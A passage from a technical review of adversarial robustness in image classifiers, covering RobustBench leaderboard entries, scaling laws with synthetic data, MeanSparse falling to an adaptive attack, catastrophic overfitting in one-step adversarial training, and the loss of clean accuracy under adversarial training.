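The first gains came with the same 50,000 training images. TRADES is a loss with separate terms for clean error and for how much an attack changes the model's predictions. In 2019, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with it reached 53.08% robust accuracy. RobustBench lists the same architecture for the 2018 network.

Early stopping achieved about the same result with ordinary PGD training. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines, even as the loss on the training images keeps falling. Early stopping saves the network at that peak. Wu and colleagues describe a later version that holds back 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40-step PGD after every pass through the data, and saves the network that does best. The main early-stopping entry scored 53.42%, 9 points above the 2018 network. Its network is also twice as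 wide as the 2018 one, so some of the gain may be due to size.

Before each update, adversarial weight perturbation shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that most raises the loss, then computes the gradient there. This favours weights that still work well when changed by a small amount, which reduces overfitting.

Robust accuracy also rose because researchers used more images and larger networks. Some used an ordinary classifier to label real images from outside CIFAR-10. Others made synthetic images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data, since a diffusion model can learn from the CIFAR-10 training set alone.

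The table pairs entries that are as similar as the list allows. All scores are the lowest known robust accuracies at 8/255, or at the nearly identical 0.031 for TRADES. "WRN" stands for WideResNet.

| Change | Network | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation, original images only | WRN-34-10 | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.1 |
| Weight perturbation, with unlabelled images | WRN-28-10 | 59.53% | 60.04% | 0.5 |
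| Adding real images from outside | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 65.87% | 8.7 |
| Larger network, original images only | WRN-34-10 to 70-16 | 56.26% | 57.61% | 1.4 |
| Larger network, with outside images | WRN-28-10 to 70-16 | 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.1 |
| Adding 1 million synthetic images | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 64.20% | 7.1 |
| From 1 million to 100 million synthetic images | WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% | 1.9 |
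| 50 million images from a better diffusion model | WRN-70-16 | 66.10% | 70.69% | 4.6 |

Entries from different papers also differ in details such as image augmentation, so these are not controlled experiments. Differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance because each score comes from 10,000 test images.

Additional images helped most, and larger networks helped more when trained on them. Weight perturbation added little once there was more data, probably because both reduce overfitting. The 2023 entry used half as many synthetic images as its predecessor but scored 4.6 points higher, so the quality of the images mattered more than their number. These findings fit the 2018 results, which also suggested that the main obstacle was generalising to new images.

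Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of synthetic data by changing only the mix of training images. Their smaller transformer's robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with the original training set alone, 73.77% with 90% synthetic images, and 73.56% with only synthetic images. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so the 17-point gain may overstate the benefit for other networks.

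### The leading entry

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network that leads the list. They kept most of the recipe behind the 70.69% entry, which Wang and colleagues had published in 2023:

- The attack during training is PGD with 10 steps of 2/255.
- The loss is TRADES, with a weight of 5 on the term for changes under attack.
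- Label smoothing moves a tenth of the target probability away from the correct class, so that the network does not become overconfident.
- The final network uses a running average of the weights from training.
- Each batch contains one original CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones.

The main changes were to scale and data. The network is a WideResNet-94-16, somewhat larger than the previous leader's WideResNet-70-16. It trained on 500 million samples, drawing on 300 million different synthetic images, compared with the previous leader's 50 million. Original photographs were not essential at this scale, since another network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7% under AutoAttack.

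Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict the loss from the resources used in training, to decide how to divide computing power between network size and data. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on synthetic datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. Seven versions of the image generators produced data of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and is zero when the two match. The FID ranged from 1.65 for the best generator to 35.54 for the worst.

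Their main formula, with the quality terms written out, is

L = A / Nᵖ + B · (1 + FID)^q / Dʳ + E · (1 + FID)^s

- L is the TRADES loss on test images, which combines clean and adversarial performance.
- N is the number of weights in the network, and A / Nᵖ is the part of the loss that a larger network can remove.
- D is the number of training images. The second term shrinks as D grows, and its size depends on the FID.
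- The last term is a floor that remains however large N and D become. With perfect synthetic data it equals E.
- A, B, E and the four exponents are constants fitted to the experiments.

The team first fitted the constants for size and amount of data to 40 training runs on the best dataset. They then held these constants fixed and fitted the two quality exponents, q and s, using three other datasets. The formula predicted the loss well on two datasets they had left out.

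The formula has a floor of 0.56 for synthetic data with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect synthetic data, so better images help even when the supply is unlimited. How best to use more computing power also depends on data quality. With good data, network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate, but with the poorest data, most of the increase should go into network size.

The formulas implied that the previous leading network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network on more images, with 79 million weights instead of 267 million. It reached 71.59% robust accuracy, nearly a percentage point higher than the larger network.

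### How far to trust the 90% plateau

After converting losses to accuracies, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect synthetic data. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ training operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the leading entry.

The estimate for human performance extrapolates far beyond the runs used in the fit. By the paper's formula for training compute, those runs needed between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, a range of about three powers of ten, and the estimate is more than nine powers of ten above the largest. It also assumes an FID of zero, which no generator reached, so it extrapolates in data quality as well as in scale.

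The plateau also depends on the choice of formula. The team fitted the data in three ways, two with a floor and one with a plain power law, which has none. For 10²⁵ operations and an FID of 1.76, the power law predicts a loss of 0.50. The other two fits have floors of 0.56 and 0.55 at that data quality, so a loss that low is impossible under them. All three fits describe the experiments reasonably well, so the experiments alone don't establish whether there is a plateau or where it is.

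The architecture matters too. All the networks in the fit were WideResNets with similar training. Wu and colleagues' transformer beat the leading entry despite training on the older set of 50 million synthetic images, which is smaller and slightly worse. Its score rose from 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the data to about 75% after 10,000. This is consistent with a plateau at 90%, but the compute needed to approach one could be quite different for other networks.

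The scaling laws are good evidence that scaling up current methods by another few powers of ten will bring slow progress. The 90% figure is closer to an educated guess.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues have a second argument for a limit near 90%, which does not depend on the formulas. They took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack, most of which it had classified correctly before the attack altered them. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled these images.

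The people chose the original label for about 64% of the attacked images on average. If they labelled all the other 7,371 test images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

Some of the attacked images had become ambiguous, and others clearly looked like a different class. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the participants made the same mistake as the network.

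The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set. The researchers say that roughly a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels, but that figure is the average human error rate. Some of those errors had nothing to do with the attack, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and people also got some of the unaltered versions wrong. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals, which implies that roughly a third of the errors would have occurred anyway.

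Even so, the finding weakens the benchmark's assumption that no change of 8/255 alters what an image shows. Without the 727 invalid images, the leading network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the human estimate 96.46%. The gap between them is about 17 points with or without those images. The invalid images explain why a perfect score may be unreasonable to expect, but not why networks do so much worse than people.

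The human result doesn't set a strict limit for networks either. Robust accuracy only requires a network to keep its original answer within the budget, which it could in principle do even on an image that has come to look like something else to people. The human estimate also comes from images designed to fool one particular network, so an attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. There were only three participants, all from the research team, so the close match to the predicted plateau could easily be a coincidence.

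### MeanSparse and the entry that fell

The second-placed entry on the CIFAR-10 list, which uses MeanSparse, has the highest AutoAttack score. Researchers add MeanSparse to a network after training. It calculates the mean of each internal feature and replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself. With a mean of 2.0 and a threshold of 0.3, for example, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while 2.5 stays the same. This removes small variations in the features and, researchers hope, adversarial perturbations with them.

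Adding MeanSparse to the leading network appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% while lowering clean accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Bunzel calls the resulting model the most robust based on these figures. But MeanSparse's operation is flat near the average, so it removes part of the gradient that attacks rely on. An adaptive attack can get around this by using the real operation to compute the network's output and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. When evaluators used this attack, robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, lower than without MeanSparse.

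The same thing happened twice more:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, modified WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case the apparent gain was 1 to 2 points, and the adaptive attack more than removed it. The first column shows the lowest known score for each original network, though these networks may not have faced equally thorough attacks. MeanSparse is relevant to the bottleneck because it is a simple form of compression. It maps many feature values to one, so the representation carries less information about the image. In this case, at least, discarding small variations mostly made the network harder to attack with standard tools. It also shows that AutoAttack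 can overestimate robustness even for a network that satisfies the leaderboard's rules.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Robust accuracy is much lower on datasets with more classes. The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255, again using 50 million synthetic images. Wu and colleagues' transformer, which is not on the list, did better on both measures, with 82.45% and 44.07%. None of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries is a bottleneck method.

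*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) points out that recent gains on CIFAR-10 came from millions of additional images, while those on ImageNet came from larger and newer networks. In the May 2026 copy of the list from Croce and colleagues, the top ImageNet network has 78.62% clean accuracy and 59.68% robust accuracy at 4/255. This perturbation budget is half the one used for CIFAR-10, so robust accuracies on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

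This ImageNet leader, *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), combines an information penalty with an adversarial form of pre-training. It hides 75% of the patches in an image, perturbs the visible ones with an attack, and trains the network to reconstruct the original image. The loss includes λ · I(x + δ; z), which penalises the information that the representation z keeps about the attacked image x + δ. MIMIR estimates this information with HSIC or a related measure of entropy. After pre-training, it trains the network to classify.

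The leaderboard provides little evidence that the penalty itself helps. The second-placed entry uses the same architecture, a large transformer called Swin-L, without MIMIR and scores 59.56%. MIMIR's lead of 0.12 points amounts to six of the 5,000 evaluation images. With the smaller Swin-B, MIMIR has lower robust accuracy, at 55.90% against 56.16%, though its clean accuracy is half a point higher. These comparisons are not controlled, but they suggest that most of the robustness comes from the adversarial training.

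### Why the gap persists

Even the best CIFAR-10 networks misclassify about a quarter of test images under attack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric explanation. They study the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% probability. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the probability passes 90%. They estimate how many independent directions the samples vary in, which they call the set's dimension.

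For an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the set of images that the network assigns to a class has a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. By the same measure, real photographs of a single class vary in only about 10 directions. The network's "cat" set therefore extends in nearly all the available directions, and most of its members look like noise. If the set for every class is this large, any image is likely to be close to a member of the wrong class.

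Salvatore and colleagues show that, in a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid, its squared distance from a random image falls steadily as its dimension rises. They also compared 18 real networks and found that the set had a lower dimension in networks with higher robust accuracy. In the most robust network, its dimension was about 250, some 25 times that of real photographs. Some samples from the few classes with the lowest dimensions, such as deer at 80 in one robust network, looked like recognisable animals.

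The link is a correlation, and nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension, so it is unclear whether doing so would make them more robust. The 90% threshold also complicates the comparison. Robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% probability even to test images they classify correctly, so the threshold selects much more extreme images for them than for ordinary networks.

If the explanation is right, robustness requires a smaller "cat" set, but the bottleneck's compression can make the set larger. A network that ignores some detail of an image gives the same answer whatever that detail is, so changing the detail never takes an image out of the set. In the toy task from Korshunova and colleagues, for example, the ideal bottleneck keeps only the sign of x₁ and accepts every possible value of x₂.

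Scale alone seems unlikely to close the gap. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by only about 3 points on average, and ten times as many weights lowered it by about 13. Their attacks used visible changes such as geometric masks and image corruptions, with no fixed budget, so the results do not apply to the 8/255 test. Still, Bartoldson and colleagues found similarly slow returns for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

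## The computing cost of adversarial training and cheaper versions of it

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every image needs a fresh attack each time the network trains on it. The leading CIFAR-10 recipe uses ten attack steps, so a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bottleneck networks trained without attacks need extra computation only for their penalty term, which for HSIC means comparing every pair of images in a batch. This saving is one of the main arguments for them, but that argument is weaker if adversarial training can work with less computation.

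### The cost of one training step

A forward pass computes the logits from an image, and a backward pass computes the gradients of the loss. At each layer, the backward pass computes one gradient for the layer's weights and another for its inputs, which is used to compute the gradients of the layer before it. Each of these takes about as much computation as the layer's forward pass. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, a backward pass takes about 2 and an ordinary training step about 3.

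Counting each attack step as a full forward and backward pass gives (10 + 1) × 3 = 33 units, or 11 times the ordinary cost. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the operations in their own training code and got 27 units, or 9 times:

| Part of the training step | Naive count | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes in 10 attack steps | 10 | 10 |
| Backward passes in 10 attack steps | 20 | 10 |
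| Prediction on the clean image, for the attack | 0 | 1 |
| Forward passes for the training loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weight update | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 33 | 27 |
| Total ÷ 3 | 11 | 9 |

The attack changes only the pixels, so it can skip the weight gradients, which saves 10 units. The TRADES loss adds 4 units, because the weight update runs both the clean and the attacked image through the network, and the attack also needs the prediction for the clean image. Bartoldson and colleagues note that reusing that prediction would save one unit.

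Ten-step PGD training without TRADES takes 20 + 3 = 23 units of computation, or 7.7 times as much as ordinary training. The seven-step recipe of Mądry and colleagues takes 17 units, or 5.7 times as much, whereas the naive count gives 8 times.

### Total operations

For a whole training run, Bartoldson and colleagues use the formula

operations ≈ 7,822 · N · D,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The constant is large because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Each use takes a multiplication and an addition, and 27 × 2 × 145 is about 7,800. The leading entry has about 365 million weights and trained on 500 million samples, which gives 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

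The 10³⁰ operations predicted for human-level robustness would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors (GPUs) available in 2024. Training the leading entry would take about five weeks on one GPU at the same speed. Even if adversarial training needed no more computation than ordinary training, reaching human-level robustness would still take about 330 years on the 25,000 GPUs. More efficient methods are therefore mainly useful for reaching today's robustness with less computation.

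### "Free" training and one-step training

In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which uses a single backward pass for both the attack and the weight update. The pass that computes the weight gradients has already done nearly all the work needed for the pixel gradients. The procedure is:

1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
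3. Update the weights with one gradient and the perturbation with the other, clipping the perturbation to the budget.
4. Repeat this m times on the same batch, then carry the perturbation over to the next batch.

Training makes m times fewer passes through the data, so it takes about as much computation in total as ordinary training. This has two drawbacks: each perturbation is slightly out of date because the weights change at the same moment, and the network trains on the same images m times in a row.

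Wong, Rice and Kolter's "fast" method of 2020 returns to the one-step attack but starts it from a random point. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, write the attack as

δ = Π( η + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ),

where η is random noise between −ε and ε for each pixel value. With a budget of 8 levels and an upward gradient, a start of +5 leads to +13, which the projection clips to +8. A start of −6 leads only to +2. The average change is three-quarters of the budget, whereas plain FGSM always uses all of it. One training step costs 2 + 3 = 5 units, or 1.7 times an ordinary step, which removes most of the cost advantage of bottleneck training.

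RobustBench lists both methods, but with different networks. The "fast" network is a PreActResNet-18, which has about a quarter as many weights as the WideResNet-34-10 used for the other two. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) make a fairer comparison by training more than 20 methods on the same ResNet-18 for 100 passes through the data, without extra images. They do not name their GPU, so their times are mainly useful for comparing the methods with each other.

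| Method | Leaderboard network | Leaderboard AutoAttack | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | ResNet-18 training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | WideResNet-34-10 | 44.04% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |
| "Free" | WideResNet-34-10 | 41.47% | 44.34% | 33 minutes |
| One step, random start | PreActResNet-18 | 43.21% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |

When PGD training, "free" training and one-step training from a random start all use early stopping and weight averaging, "free" training scores 6 points lower than PGD and one-step training scores 7 points lower, but both train about 3.5 times as fast. The leaderboard shows a gap of only 1 to 3 points because its PGD baseline is a 2018 network trained without early stopping or weight averaging.

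### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail completely. Partway through a run that looks normal, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, often within a single pass through the data, while accuracy on clean images and under the one-step attack stays high or rises. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The FGSM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues, which had 0.0% accuracy under PGD, fit the same pattern.

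A random start makes the collapse less likely but doesn't prevent it. In *RegMix*, Liu and Ojha (2025) compared the best and last checkpoints of a ResNet-18 trained this way. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 37.07% to 0.00%, while clean accuracy rose from 73.81% to 83.82%.

Mehouachi and Jabari trained a WideResNet-28-10 at several budgets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at the training budget:

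| Budget | Plain one-step | One step, random start | Adaptive l^p step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 87.86% / 61.58% | 86.58% / 54.85% | 85.71% / 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% / 0.00% | 80.14% / 35.77% | 79.81% / 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 80.23% / 0.00% | 61.65% / 0.00% | 71.12% / 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 74.61% / 0.00% | 69.20% / 0.00% | 58.43% / 25.89% |

The last column shows the paper's remedy. Plain one-step training works at 4/255 and fails completely at 8/255. The random-start figure at 8/255 is uncertain because the same paper also reports 0.00% for this method and budget under 50-step PGD. The clean accuracies also differ, so the two figures probably come from different runs, only some of which collapsed. The same failure occurs on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with plain one-step attacks kept 25.86% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 4/255 but only 0.08% at 6/255.

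Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse more closely by saving a network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine of the angle between the directions of the one-step and PGD attacks fell from 0.82 to 0.00, meaning the two directions had become unrelated. By then the network was training on images that were harmless to it, much like clean ones, which explains why clean accuracy improved.

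### Two explanations

Mehouachi and Jabari trace the collapse to the sign function in FGSM. Suppose an image had only four pixel values, with the gradient (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). FGSM moves all four values by the full ε, although three of them barely affect the loss. The more the gradient concentrates in a few values, the less the attack direction resembles it. They measure concentration with the participation ratio,

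PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²,

where ‖g‖₁ and ‖g‖₂ are the l1 and l2 norms of the gradient g. The ratio is roughly the number of values that matter. It equals 4 when all four are the same size and 1.06 in this example. In their experiments it dropped sharply just as the collapse began.

Their remedy replaces the l-infinity norm in the training attack with an l^p norm, which gives the step

δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

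Setting p to infinity gives FGSM. At p = 4, the example gradient produces changes of about (1.00, 0.22, 0.22, 0.22) times ε, and at p = 2 the last three values shrink to 0.01. Low values of p avoid collapse but train the network on weaker attacks. Networks trained with p fixed at 2 or 4 reached only 20% to 40% accuracy under 50-step PGD, and those trained with p at 32 or more eventually collapsed. The adaptive method therefore chooses p separately for each image and lowers it when the gradient is concentrated.

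Pan argues that training fails to correct the faulty attack because the training loss hardly changes during the collapse. He compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from the same run, which was still robust, and tested points on the straight line between them. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level along the whole line, but accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by about 70% or more. Because the loss is almost flat in that direction, its gradient does little to move the weights back.

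The two accounts are compatible, but neither is complete. The drop in the participation ratio at the moment of collapse could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. The adaptive step also doesn't always prevent collapse. With a setting tuned on CIFAR-10, training on CIFAR-100 still collapsed at a late stage.

### Detecting the collapse during training

Neither the training loss nor one-step accuracy reveals the failure, so detecting it requires regular tests with a stronger attack. Pan and Yao held back 1,000 training images and ran 10-step PGD on them after every pass through the data. By the unit count above, this adds less than a tenth to the computation of one-step training. A weaker test can miss the failure. One network still had 86% accuracy against 3-step PGD when 10-step PGD had already broken it.

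Pan's rule is to act when this accuracy falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. Over 600 passes through the data in healthy runs, it never fell by more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a fall of at least 9.6, which leaves a narrow margin for setting the threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points triggered the response one pass earlier than a threshold of 10, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 7.94%.

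There are earlier signs for anyone willing to check more often:

- The match between the one-step and PGD directions weakened over 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, with the cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32.
- A few training attacks begin to lower the loss on their images instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these abnormal adversarial examples and describes a penalty that suppresses them.

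Monitoring PGD accuracy on held-out images can miss a loss of robustness, so a final AutoAttack test is still necessary. One of Pan's networks kept a high PGD accuracy on those images after it had lost its robustness on test images.

### The best fast methods of 2025 and 2026

Attempts to prevent the collapse include adding noise, adapting the step size and starting the attack from perturbations found earlier in training, according to *SORA* (2026). Some remedies lose most of the time saved. GradAlign, which penalises differences between the gradients at neighbouring points, took 94 minutes in Pan and Yao's benchmark and reached 47.99%.

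The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for a ResNet-18. Every row except the weight reset comes from Pan and Yao; Pan tested the reset under the same protocol.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 117 minutes |
| Weight reset (2026) | 50.45% | 27.15% | 63 minutes |
| NuAT (2021) | 50.10% | 14.41% | 49 minutes |
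| LIET (2025) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 43 minutes |
| FGSM-RS-CS (2023) | 48.64% | 26.20% | 30 minutes |
| Plain one-step | 37.28% | 16.62% | 33 minutes |

Plain one-step training scores well above zero here because the protocol keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy, which was saved before any collapse.

Pan's own method, the weight reset, trains with a one-step attack and two penalties on the difference between the logits for clean and attacked images. When PGD accuracy on the held-back images drops by more than 8 points, it replaces the current weights with their running average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. Pan acknowledges that four successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%. The method's lead over PGD on CIFAR-100 may not be real, because it is only a quarter of a point and Pan seems to have chosen the penalty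 weights by comparing AutoAttack scores on the test images.

Other recent results are similar. Mehouachi and Jabari ran their adaptive step under the same protocol and got 46.77% on CIFAR-10. Adding a noisy start and a penalty on changes in the logits raised this to 49.62%, in about 24 minutes on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Liu and Ojha's RegMix scored 49.86% in their own tests, compared with 48.93% for PGD training. Both scores are below the 50.49% that Pan and Yao got from PGD with weight averaging.

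### What fast training still loses

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. These methods easily beat their plain PGD network, which scored 44.33%, but that network apparently lacks the weight averaging that the fast methods use. With averaging, PGD has the highest CIFAR-10 score in the benchmark, ahead of the best fast methods by half a point or less. For a small network without extra data, fast training therefore takes roughly half the time or less and loses very little robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is also slightly lower, at 80.68% for LIET and 82.36% for PGD with averaging.

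Tests with PGD alone understate the loss in robustness. Under 50-step PGD, LIET scored 55.97% and PGD training with averaging scored 54.17%, but PGD training with averaging scored higher under AutoAttack.

A bigger weakness of these methods is that their results are unreliable. NuAT came close to PGD on CIFAR-10 but fell to 14.41% on CIFAR-100. ELLE, another method in the benchmark, averaged 32.46% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, so the same settings could produce a robust network or a useless one. PGD training with averaging varied by less than 0.2 points.

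It is also unclear whether fast methods work at the scale of the leading networks. The best entry that RobustBench labels as fast adversarial training has 44.83% robust accuracy, while the leading entry has 73.71% and used ten attack steps per image. The ResNet-18 experiments used no synthetic images, so they can't show whether one-step training would benefit as much as multi-step training from hundreds of millions of them.

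## The loss of clean accuracy under adversarial training

Adversarial training takes extra computing time and also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Most images a deployed classifier receives come from ordinary users, not attackers, so losing a few points of clean accuracy can outweigh a large gain in robustness. Bottleneck methods might have an advantage here, since Fischer and Alemi claim that CEB improves robustness without lowering clean accuracy.

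The most direct way to measure the loss is to train the same network both ways. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, did this on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network. They attacked each version with PGD at the budget in the first column:

| Budget | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training |
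|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy was 92.20% with ordinary training and 12.6 points lower with adversarial training at 8/255. Filling half of each batch with unaltered images recovered 5.2 of those points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the network. In the 2018 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, it was 13.3 points for the simple network and 7.9 for the wide one.

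The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the amount of training data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on very few images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, because the perturbed images acted as extra training data. The benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

### VanillaBench

Papers on robust networks rarely report how an ordinary network would do on the same images. Bunzel's VanillaBench adds this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. It subtracts the clean accuracy of an ordinary reference model from that of each robust model, using several references:

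- the best, the median and the top-ten median of the ordinary models on Papers with Code, a site that collects published results;
- the best ordinary model published by the end of the robust model's year;
- an ordinary network with the same architecture, or with a similar one if no accuracy is available for the exact match.

The table gives the mean loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column leaves out the approximate matches.

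| Test | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against best | Loss against median | Loss against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
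| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

Matching models by year makes little difference, because the best ordinary models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 date from 2020 or earlier. The ten most robust models in each test have above-average clean accuracy but still trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet.

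Some figure captions in the paper contradict these tables. One gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, which is well below the mean in the tables.

### Problems with the comparison

The gap in clean accuracy between an adversarially trained model and the best ordinary model reflects differences in architecture and data as well as the effect of adversarial training. The best ImageNet model, for example, is CoCa, a large model trained on both images and text. Bunzel also computed each reference score without models that used extra data, but the best score stayed the same in all four tests, so the filter probably missed some of those models.

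Matching by architecture is better, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate, and those for CIFAR-100 seem to contain a mistake. The top CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy and a reported loss of 20.21 points, which implies that its ordinary counterpart scored 95.34%. Bunzel gives exactly that score for a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the 17.5-point average is almost certainly too high. The 14.0 points from exact matches are more credible, though they come from only ten models.

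On CIFAR-10, the approximate matches may instead understate the loss. Bunzel uses the same 95.34% as the reference for the much larger WideResNet-70-16, although the smaller WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.00%.

Synthetic images are a bigger problem for the comparison, because the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench all use, or build on, networks trained with at least 20 million of them, while the matched ordinary networks were trained on the standard training set. A robust WideResNet-70-16 trained only on original images has 85.29% clean accuracy, 10.1 points below Bunzel's reference. With 50 million synthetic images, the same architecture reaches 93.25%, 2.1 points below. An ordinary network might also improve with those images, so the 2.1-point gap probably understates how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses when both networks have the same data.

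The averages also combine very different defences. Four of the CIFAR-10 models have almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so their losses are weak evidence of how much clean accuracy a model loses by becoming robust. The smallest loss relative to the best ordinary model, 4.27 points, comes from a system that contains an ordinary network. Bunzel attributes this loss to MixedNUTS, but it implies a clean accuracy of 95.23%, which is the figure for an earlier system called Adaptive Smoothing.

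A loss of roughly 8 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is a reasonable summary of the published models, but not a good estimate of the minimum loss that adversarial training requires.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some loss may be unavoidable, and they construct a task where it provably is. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean η·y and standard deviation 1, where η = 3/√d.

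With d = 10,000, η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03·y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is wrong 0.13% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by 0.06, or 2η. If the label is +1, lowering each weak feature by 0.06 moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which is its mean when the label is −1. The same change to x₁ only moves it from 1 to 0.94.

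| Representation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under this attack | Information about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 95% | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| Sign of the average weak feature | 99.87% | 0.13% | 0.99 bits |

The last column shows that both representations keep 1 bit about the input, so the fragile one scores better on the information bottleneck (IB) objective whatever the value of β.

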